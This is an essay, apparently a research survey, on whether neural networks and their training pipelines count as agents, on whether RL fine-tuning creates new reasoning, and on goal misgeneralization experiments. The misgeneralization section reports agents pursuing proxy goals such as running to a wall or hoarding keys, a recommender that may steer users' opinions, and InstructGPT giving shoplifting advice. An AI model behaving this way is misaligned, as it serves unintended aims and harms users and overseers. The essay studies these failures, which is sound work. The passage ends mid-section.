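Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent.

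They draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. Most trained systems would adopt a different policy only if they were retrained in the changed environment. The system that includes the training process is therefore an agent, but the learned policy generally is not, because it is frozen.

For example, suppose a language model learned in fine-tuning that a certain command saves a file. If the command had deleted files during training, the model would have earned low scores for using it, and training would have favoured another command. If the command starts deleting files after release, and nothing in the context reveals this, the model will keep using it.

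Including the training process also matters in practice. Some researchers worry that recommender programs push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to reward the program for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. But developers usually build such a model from records of what users did after seeing recommendations. If recommendations affected people's opinions differently, the records would differ, and so would the model and the trained program. Kenton and colleagues therefore think the program may still influence opinions in a goal-directed way. Testing only the finished program could miss this, because its policy is fixed and would stay the same even if recommendations affected opinions differently. A chatbot's training is similarly sensitive to whatever wins people over when it uses a reward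 model learned from human raters.

### Opposite verdicts on the same network

Butlin prefers to say that a program remains an agent after its learning stops, because learning explains its actions. He could agree with Kenton and colleagues on every fact about the model with the save command, including how it learned the command and that it will keep using it, and still disagree with them about whether it is an agent. Butlin bases agency on how the behaviour came about, whereas Kenton and colleagues base it on how the system would respond to a change. Their accounts also differ on other cases.

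| Case | Butlin | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing program that is still learning from rewards | Agent | Agent |
| The same program with its policy frozen | Agent | Generally not an agent |
| Program that learns which of several levers pays best | Usually not an agent | Agent |
| Image classifier together with its training program | Not an agent | Agent |
| Perfect replica of a rat, formed by chance | Not an agent at first | Agent |

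(The last two verdicts in the right-hand column follow from the definition, though Kenton and colleagues don't discuss those cases.)

The image classifier counts as an agent because its training would have produced different answers if the penalties for errors had been different. Pretraining a language model passes the test for the same reason. A training pipeline can therefore meet the causal definition of agency, but this does not show whether a given stage resembles natural selection, conditioning or trial and error.

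The causal definition is the better guide to what a released model will do when circumstances change, because it is about how the model responds to such changes. Butlin's account better explains why the model uses the save command at all and why losing the file counts as a failure.

The causal definition also relies on history once it includes the process of creation. Suppose the firm that made a thermostat closed thirty years ago. Its designers would have built the thermostat differently had it been meant for a cooling unit, but nobody will redesign it now. The agency of the thermostat and its designers is then a fact about the past, much like the facts about learning that Butlin relies on. Similarly, a language model and its pipeline can respond to new changes only while developers keep gathering evidence and retraining. If a company publishes a model's weights and then abandons them, the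 process that would have corrected the network no longer exists, even though the network's history is the same.

Reinforcement learning has no standard answer to whether the agent is the network or its training process. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe that the field has standard mathematical models of an environment but none of an agent. They also criticise treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop, and want more research on agents that keep adapting. By that standard, freezing a network's weights removes something central to being an agent, even if the network performs its task perfectly.

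### Whether every tool is part of an agent

The conclusion about the thermostat applies to many other objects. Manufacturers would have made scissors stronger if they had to cut thicker cloth, and engineers would have designed a bridge differently if it had to carry heavier lorries. If scissors and their makers together form an agent, then calling a network and its training pipeline an agent tells us very little about networks.

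A commenter on the forum post announcing *Discovering Agents* objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that a system combined with the process that created it is a strange candidate for an agent. The strangeness is probably not a serious problem, since a company is also spread over many places and years. It matters more that in the scissors example, people who would be agents anyway do all the adapting.

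*Discovering Agents* tests whether one variable directly affects another by varying the first and holding everything else fixed. This suggests a way to check whether adaptation depends on the people who make a system. Suppose the cloth that scissors have to cut gets thicker, but the makers of the scissors don't know and carry on as before. The scissors come out the same. Now suppose that during fine-tuning a bug makes the save command delete files, and no developer notices. The model's scores fall when it uses the command, and the training program makes the command less likely, so something has adapted even though the developers did nothing new.

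This gives a reason for counting the network, the scoring and the update program as one system during fine-tuning, because they respond together to consequences that nobody has noticed, but it gives no reason to include the engineers. The procedure is also unreliable for deciding whether people and a program form one agent or two. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a human and a robot decide separately but pursue the same outcome, and the procedure wrongly assigns all the decisions to a single agent. It might make the same mistake with developers and a training program that pursued the same score.

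### A fixed network that learns of a change

Kenton and colleagues say only that a frozen policy *in general* is not an agent, which leaves room for exceptions. Imagine three fixed programs in the mouse's place. One always heads right. Another sees where the cheese is and heads towards it, so it copes when the cheese moves, but not when the ice gets so bad that it should aim the other way. The last reads a note that gives the values of *p* and *q*, and heads right whenever

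$$(2p-1)(2q-1) > 0$$

The expression on the left is the chance of getting the cheese by heading right minus the chance of getting it by heading left. With the original values, it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This program responds correctly to every change described in the note, although nobody adjusts the program.

Whether the note-reading program passes the causal test depends on what counts as its policy. If the policy is the complete rule that turns notes into moves, the program fails, because the new note has changed only the input. If the policy is the rule the program follows under a particular note, such as "head right", the program passes, because its policy has changed in response to the changed consequences of the move. The same applies to a language model that stops using the save command when a message says that the command now deletes files.

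Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, support counting this as adaptation. (Both were also among the authors of *Discovering Agents*.) They define adaptation as the ability to keep regret low in a changed environment, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one. A system can achieve this by retraining, or by applying what it already knows to the new circumstances. To study adaptation without retraining, they write the policy as

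$$\pi(d \mid \text{observations}, \sigma)$$

where *d* is the decision and σ describes what has changed. The weights behind this policy can stay fixed throughout. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received a certain treatment. The doctor can't try out random decisions on the patients and see what happens, so the adjustment has to come from existing knowledge of how the treatment affects diseases and symptoms.

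Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that keeps regret low across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment. When regret is small, the possible error in the model shrinks in proportion to it. The result doesn't depend on the agent's architecture or training.

A simple bet illustrates the method of proof. An agent bets on rain or sunshine and wins one point if it is right. An experimenter tells it that a machine will make it rain with probability *r*, and that otherwise the weather will take its natural course. If the natural chance of rain is ρ, the total chance is *r* + (1 − *r*)ρ, and an optimal agent will switch its bet to rain when this passes one half. If the agent switches at *r* = 0.375, the experimenter can work out from its bets alone that ρ is 0.2. The full proof combines many such switching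 points to recover all the causal relations that affect the agent's success.

The theorem covers only tasks like betting on the weather, in which the decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine success. The mouse example falls outside the theorem because the mouse's choice moves the mouse. Most tasks in which a language model uses tools fall outside it too, though Richens and Everitt expect that the result could be extended. The range of changes is also very large, and a real model will probably cope with only some of them. Finally, Richens and Everitt study agents that already know what has changed, which is easier than having to notice it.

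Still, fixed weights don't in principle prevent a network from adapting, provided it already contains the knowledge it needs. That brings a frozen network closer to the third rung of Dennett's ladder, where a creature uses information about the world to rule out bad actions before trying them. But the theorem doesn't show that the network uses its model before it acts, because an enormous table listing the right decision for every possible change would contain the same information. Being told about a change is also different from learning by trial and error, so the second rung needs separate evidence.

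MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, link these ideas to Dennett's four creatures. They treat adaptation as a matter of degree. In cold weather a person can put on a coat at once, whereas a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. They think language models probably belong on the top level, with Gregorian creatures, because people can teach them things in a prompt and because the models learned so much from humans in pretraining. The first reason concerns what the deployed network can do, and the second concerns how it came to be.

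Their suggestion to measure the speed of adaptation is more helpful than the label. If the save command starts deleting files, a deployed model that reads about the change may respond within the same answer. A training program may need many attempts, and developers may take weeks. All three responses can occur in the history of one model, and giving that model a single place on the ladder would obscure their differences.

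### Whether agency depends on the frame

The note-reading program was an agent under one description and not under another. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency in general depends on the description in this way. Their definition, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that applying each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

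One has to choose where to draw an agent's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The boundary of a program that learns with a neural network could include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. For a language model, it might include the program that samples tokens, the notes that the software saves or, during fine-tuning, the program that updates the weights.

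The source of an action depends on which variables the observer considers. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall is not the source of its fall when a wrecking ball knocks it down. For a stricter test, Abel and colleagues turn to *Discovering Agents*, where the answer depends on which variables the causal diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues show this with a thermometer. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is a decision and accuracy is its goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out accuracy instead, the thermometer becomes the goal of the blueprint.

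Attributing goals to a system requires a principle for ruling out silly ones. Without one, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. They need a further standard, such as a preference for simple goals.

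Whether a fixed policy adapts depends on which changes count. If any change in output is enough, it adapts, because it produces different actions in different situations. If the policy itself must change, it doesn't adapt, because it always treats the same situation in the same way. The case of the program with the note depends on which of these standards is used.

Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that some choice is necessary. A reward of zero is consistent with all behaviour and so predicts none of it, which is a good reason to reject it. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be one principle. If so, some frames are better than others for a given purpose. They argue philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work.

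Many quantities in physics are relative, but people can still agree on the facts. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, but everyone agrees on whether the train hits the buffers. Similarly, people who draw the boundary of a language model differently can agree that its weights stay fixed until somebody retrains it, and on whether it stops using the save command when a message warns it.

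The number of agents may also vary with how much detail the description of a system includes. In some reinforcement learning systems, a critic estimates the reward of each possible action and an actor chooses the action with the best estimate. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when they describe both parts, since the critic aims at accurate estimates and the actor at high ones. With fewer variables, they find one agent that aims at reward. Kenton said in an online comment that he expected some agency to remain after this kind of simplification, though he had no results on the question.

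Because agency depends on the modeller's frame, there may be no fact about whether the network alone or the network with its pipeline is *the* agent. But there are facts about which parts respond to which changes, and some frames don't suit some questions. In the thermometer example, the modeller who leaves out the blueprint still finds an agent because the temperature scale changes before anyone builds the thermometer. Nobody can make an equivalent change to a network whose training is over, so anyone who wants to know what a released model will do has to choose a frame in which its training has already happened.

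### Whether a selecting process has purposes

A process can respond to consequences without wanting anything. If the climate gets colder, natural selection may lead a species to evolve warmer fur, because the cold kills more of the animals with thin fur. If the climate had become hotter instead, selection would have favoured thinner fur. By the causal definition, the species together with natural selection could still count as an agent.

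Biologists often use the language of purpose anyway. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit, 2021) notes that popular culture describes "mother nature" as choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes this habit from treating an evolved organism as if it were pursuing a goal such as survival. He regards the organism as the standard case. A summary of his later work, *Concepts of Agency in Biology* (Okasha, 2023), adds that biologists sometimes treat genes or groups this way too, but not usually the evolutionary process itself. Biologists use such talk to understand how evolution shaped behaviour, and it leaves open whether organisms really are agents.

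Okasha argues that treating something as an agent works best when it has unity of purpose. An animal's eyes, legs and stomach mostly contribute to the same end, so it makes sense to ask what the animal is trying to achieve. But selection can also favour genes that don't serve the organism's apparent purposes. Some genes in mice spread by disabling sperm that lack them, even though this harms the males that carry them. It would be a mistake to explain these genes as part of the mouse's strategy.

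The training pipeline as a whole has little unity of purpose. Pretraining favours likely text, including common mistakes. Raters favour answers they approve of, and developers may want a product that is cheap to run. A single stage with one scoring rule comes closer to having one purpose, so reinforcement fine-tuning is a better candidate than the whole pipeline for being treated as if it were an agent. A network that went through all of the stages might acquire a mixture of aims, or it might be more unified than the process that made it, as a mouse is more unified than natural selection.

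The pipeline also differs from natural selection because it includes people who want things. A farmer who breeds sheep for thick wool would select for something else if the price of wool collapsed, but the sheep would go on growing wool. The purpose of the fleece is therefore the farmer's, even though selection shaped the fleece. The farmer also bred the sheepdog for a purpose, but the dog changes course by itself when a sheep bolts. Being bred for a purpose therefore doesn't settle whether an animal has purposes of its own, which depends on what it does when the results of its actions change.

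The view that all the purposes in the pipeline belong to people, and that the update program is only their tool, is plausible when training produces what the developers wanted, but less so when it produces something nobody wanted. If a faulty scoring rule favours long answers, training makes answers longer, and if it had favoured short answers, training would have made them shorter. Training raises the score whether or not the score reflects what anyone intended, so in the causal sense the network and the update program are directed at something that the developers' purposes don't explain. This is a very minimal kind of purpose, because nobody holds it and the update program has no concept of a long answer. It ends when training does, unless the network has acquired an aim of its own that keeps it acting in the same way.

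## Experiments on whether reinforcement fine-tuning selects or creates behaviour

Rewards can make an existing behaviour more frequent or build a new one. A dog that sometimes barks will bark more if barking earns biscuits. A trainer who wants a dog to fetch a drink from the fridge has to build that behaviour up from simpler ones, because no untrained dog does it. If reinforcement fine-tuning only makes existing behaviours more frequent, it resembles selection from a fixed repertoire, and nearly everything a model can do comes from its earlier training. If it also builds new behaviours, it resembles skill learning, or the way natural selection produced web-spinning over many generations.

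### Counting attempts

To tell these apart, researchers compare a trained model with its base model, the version from which reinforcement started. A higher score is not enough, because the base model may have been able to solve the same problems but seldom did. Researchers therefore let both models try each problem many times. The measure pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

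$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A 10% of the time and B 2% of the time. After reinforcement fine-tuning, it solves A 80% of the time and never solves B.

| | First problem | Second problem | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model solves almost all the problems and the trained model solves only half. If reinforcement had created a new ability, the trained model should stay ahead on at least some problems when both models get many attempts.

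Sampling the base model *k* times can show only that a behaviour is out of reach within *k* attempts, not that it is new in an absolute sense. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually write any answer.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for open Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion weights, using tasks in mathematics, programming and mathematical questions about images. In one experiment, they used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

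| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but the range of problems it could solve shrank. The same pattern appeared in programming and in the questions about images. On AIME 2024, an American school competition with 30 problems, one base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23.

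Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement training makes models better at finding, in one attempt, solutions they could already produce, but doesn't give them new ways of reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, raised its score at every *k*, which makes sense because the stronger model supplied new solutions.

Their figures from early in training fit this conclusion less well. Of the six reinforcement algorithms they compared, one (Reinforce++) ended about half a point above the base model at pass@256 on all three sets of problems. Differences this small, in either direction, may be due to chance. The clear decline came with longer training.

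Large *k* can also reward lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 64% of the time. This probably favours base models, whose answers are more varied. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school problems, the base model solved 25 less than 5% of the time, and it had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On AIME it had one for five of six, leaving out an unclear case. The base model also caught up in programming, which is a better check because code that passes a whole set of tests is hard to produce by luck. So guessing explains some of the base models' success at large *k*, but not most of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a different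 measure, CoT-Pass@K, which takes the written reasoning into account as well as the final answer, and argues that reinforcement does promote correct reasoning.

### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, tested whether longer reinforcement training has a greater effect. During a long run, a model's answers tend to become so similar that little variety is left to reward. ProRL counters this by penalising the model for departing from a reference copy of itself, and it periodically resets the reference. Liu and colleagues argued that a base model can match the further-trained model only in areas where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement can greatly extend reasoning elsewhere.

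In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested two ProRL models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. The second model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Only nine of the 48 gains were in mathematics, although mathematics made up nearly half of the questions. This gives some support to the view that reinforcement adds more outside well-practised areas, but losses outside mathematics still exceeded gains, by 113 to 39.

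Results varied by puzzle. On a task about colouring the points of a network, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time on a single attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model scored 40% and ProRL 30%. On a few other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried.

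Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. A model that solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average will fail every time in a set of 4,096 attempts about 37% of the time. But chance alone should produce roughly as many gains as losses, so the net loss is probably real.

The base model had already learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained by reinforcement. The comparison therefore measures what further reinforcement added to that model, rather than what reinforcement adds to pretraining alone.

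### What a fall in pass@k hides

A model can show a net loss and still have learned something new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that most updates in standard training are made on problems where they can't raise pass@256. Developers often sample eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model's success rate is probably near 1/8, and at that rate its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion. Further training makes the model more reliable on such a problem, but it also concentrates probability on the kinds of answer the model already gives most often, and rare solutions to other problems can disappear.

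In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

Chen and colleagues then trained the model only on problems where all eight answers had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. With no successes to reward, the updates could only shift probability from failed answers to others. This is stronger evidence than the count of gains and losses because it shows that changing the training changed the outcome. It also suggests that the shrinkage Yue and colleagues found comes partly from how developers allocate training.

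### Building behaviour from parts

Nobody knows everything in a commercial model's pretraining data, so it is hard to tell whether a solution is new to the model. Several groups have therefore built small artificial tasks in which they control what a model learns before reinforcement fine-tuning.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman taught a model arithmetic with eleven numbers under made-up names. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several steps, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Different versions of the model learned from worked examples to reason forwards, backwards or both, and then got reinforcement on longer problems. Before reinforcement, the version that knew both methods chose between them at random. It soon learned to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy on the longer problems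 rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. The version that knew only backward reasoning went from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that suit this method, but it stayed at about 12% on the others and never discovered forward reasoning. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports that in ordinary mathematics, accuracy after reinforcement stayed near zero in most settings where problems required a new kind of strategy.

Results conflict on whether a model can learn through reinforcement to combine skills it already has, which is a smaller step than inventing a strategy. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues used functions that transform strings of letters. Once a model had learned the individual functions, reinforcement enabled it to work out combinations it hadn't seen, including ones longer than any in its training. Next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect. In Krishnamurthy and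 colleagues' experiment, the model could do the separate parts, but reinforcement on chains of three to five parts brought no improvement unless the worked examples had included chains of two.

The starting point may explain the difference. In a post, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement on even simple combinations was enough, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had to start with three parts. A model may occasionally get a two-part problem right by chance, which gives training something to reward, but it will almost never get a five-part one right that way. In line with this, *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part ones, from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion.

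A model can also come to solve new problems without learning any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this by how errors compound. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If reinforcement on shorter problems raises that rate to 98% per step, the model will complete the solution 36% of the time. Measured by pass@*k*, this is a new ability, although the model could already do every step.

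The best evidence that reinforcement can create new steps is in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. For example, if "ae" shortens to "c" and "bc" shortens to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Pretraining showed only single steps. During reinforcement, the network had to reduce a long string to one letter, and its reward depended only on the format and the final letter. Solving the harder problems one step at a time took more text than the network could write, so it needed shortcuts such as going from "bae" straight to "a".

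The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after reinforcement, the network reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check every step it wrote. At first the network mostly got better at single steps. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. By the end, most of the shortcuts the network used were ones it had discovered earlier.

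They compared this with training the network only to imitate its own successful answers, which led to many more invalid shortcuts. The reason is that a successful answer can contain a bad step that did no harm. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose *n* of *G* answers to a problem succeed, and a certain kind of step occurs in *k*₊ of the successes and *k*₋ of the failures. GRPO makes the step more or less common according to the sign of

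$$\frac{k_+}{n} - \frac{k_-}{G-n}$$

If an invalid shortcut occurs in one of two successful attempts (0.50) and four of six failed ones (0.67), GRPO makes it rarer because it is more common among the failures. Imitation would instead copy it from the successful attempt that used it.

That result comes from a tiny artificial language, but Abdulsalam and colleagues found something similar when they trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to simplify logical circuits. It learned compressed solutions that the model had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training.

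### Tasks with tools

In a long task with tools, what the model does first determines what it finds out next, so reinforcement might be more likely to create new behaviour. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with a 7-billion-weight model that could search a small collection of texts. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, it had to look up the director and then search for that name. On 100 questions of this type, with 64 attempts each, the base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81. On a single attempt the trained model was slightly worse, at 33.5% against 36.3%, so the two results together reversed the usual pattern.

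Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of what the model can do, but the evidence is thin. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A base model that solved a question once in a hundred attempts would also fail all 64 attempts more than half the time. The comparison with imitation is firmer. A version that learned from expert solutions to the same training problems solved only 73 questions. The reinforced model solved nine questions that this version missed, and missed only one that it solved. Two searches are far fewer than the hundreds of actions in a long programming task, so results for such tasks could differ again.

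### Selection over many rounds

Zhai and colleagues say that reinforcement expanded their model's abilities by "reweighting" strategies it already had. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses the same idea to reach the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement without outside help can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model contains.

Reweighting limits a single update much more than a long series of them. Suppose a solution needs three unusual moves, each with an independent probability of 1 in 100. The base model will combine them once in a million attempts on average. But if each move also helps with some easier problem, training can make the moves common one at a time. Once each has a probability of one half, the model will combine all three in one attempt out of eight. If the moves are useless separately, training can't reinforce them until the model happens to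 produce all three together. Natural selection has the same limitation, and it still produced spiders' webs, because simpler webs also caught flies. Selecting and creating are therefore compatible, and these experiments measure how far a particular amount of training took a particular model beyond its starting point.

Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, reinforcement fine-tuning still belongs on the second rung, because learning by trial and error does not require inventing new behaviour. For example, a rat that learns to turn left in a maze could already turn left before training.

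The experiments bear more on how much of a model's behaviour its rewards explain, which on Butlin's account determines how far that behaviour consists of actions. In the network-colouring task, rewards explain why the ProRL model is so reliable, but its ability to find a correct colouring came from earlier training. Rewards explain why the network in Abdulsalam and colleagues' study can use shortcuts at all. Most of the behaviour in these studies is closer to the colouring case, but the models had at most 32 billion weights, and companies may train larger ones for much longer. A chatbot that checks its sums probably learned how to check from people's written examples, even if it checks so often because checking led to higher scores.

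## Experiments on whether a network adopts the aim it was trained for

A network trained with rewards may end up with a different aim from the one its developers intended. Nobody would notice in situations like those of its training, because a network that aims at the reward, one that aims at something that usually accompanied it, and one with no aims at all could behave in the same way. New situations can reveal the difference. If all the purposes belonged to the training pipeline, a network in a new setting should either keep doing what its training scored highly or stop behaving competently. If it competently and consistently pursues something else, that direction comes from the network in its current state.

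### A coin in a new place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of the game CoinRun, with enemies and obstacles. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level, and nothing for anything else. They then tested the agent with the coin in a random place that it could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

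This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that had forgotten how to jump would also miss the coin, but because it had lost an ability. On Butlin's account, the CoinRun agent fails, because its goal is still the coin that training rewarded it for reaching. An observer who saw only the test would say that the agent was trying to reach the right-hand end and succeeded.

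Counting coins understates the effect, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The reward was correct throughout, so a faulty scoring rule can't explain the result. In the original training levels, the coin was always at the end, so the agent could earn the reward without distinguishing the two. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test.

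An agent can learn the wrong goal even when training distinguishes it from the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. In the test, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner brought an agent only roughly to the cheese. The agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

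In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting another key was always useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was already carrying. The agent now pursued keys for their own sake, although in training they had only been a means to the reward.

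### A goal or a habit

A rival interpretation is that the CoinRun agent has no goal and has only learned a habit of moving right. One of Langosco and colleagues' tests supports this. Their agent has an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how promising each situation is. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall would have stopped there, and one whose goal was the coin would have turned round. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, although they share most of one network.

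*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a causal test of intention to the same game. An agent that goes to the end of the level only to get the coin has no reason to go there when the coin is directly in front of it. The original CoinRun agent goes there anyway, so getting the coin was not its reason, though it may have had another aim. An agent trained with coins in many places does change course, so it passes the test.

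Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to compare the two readings mathematically. Take the path τ that a system follows. On one hypothesis, the system is an agent pursuing some reward *R*. On the other, it is a device *d*, which follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does. Averaging over all the rewards and all the devices under consideration gives

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

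where η is how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. If the path earns little reward but is more probable on the agent hypothesis, it counts as goal misgeneralization.

The researchers tested the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random unless it happened to cross a memorised route. This shows that the definition can work, but it doesn't refute the habit reading of CoinRun. The researchers constructed these paths to imitate the two kinds of failure, and the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments. The devices could also detect only the kind of square in front of them, so the comparison left out richer habits, such as taking the next step towards the top corner from any square.

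In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call behaviour consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the network internally represents the goal or desires it. This definition suits engineers who want to predict damage, but it doesn't distinguish a goal from a sufficiently effective habit.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples shows why the difference between a goal and a habit matters less than it seems to for a frozen network. An agent in a simulated world earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed every time. In training, a partner often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited them in the wrong order. The agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, doing far worse than if it had moved at random, even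 though it could observe its past rewards. When the researchers instead turned its view of the world upside down, it got stuck. Whether following was a goal or a habit, it was organised enough to continue with a changed partner and despite the penalties.

An aim can also go wrong in a network whose weights are still changing. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent that never stopped learning earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. It therefore became good at chopping, cleared nearly all the trees, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where the trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it drove them to extinction. Continued learning can correct a wrong aim, but only if the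 agent can still try again after its mistakes.

Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples don't show how common it is. They are also unsure whether their one example from a widely used language model, InstructGPT, shows the effect. The model gave detailed advice on shoplifting, perhaps because training had mostly taught it to be informative. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so the training may have rewarded such answers.

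### Preferences that no reward had set

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested 108 agents on many choices each, because a single change to a game can't show whether an agent has stable preferences. The agents learned to steer through mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They gained 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object each. The other 96 started as copies of these, then trained on a second object.

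In the test, each maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on, and ran 100 mazes for each pair. The agents had learned nothing in training about how to choose in most of these cases, so they might have chosen erratically.

If an agent's preferences are coherent, one score *s* for each object should be enough to predict its choices:

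$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

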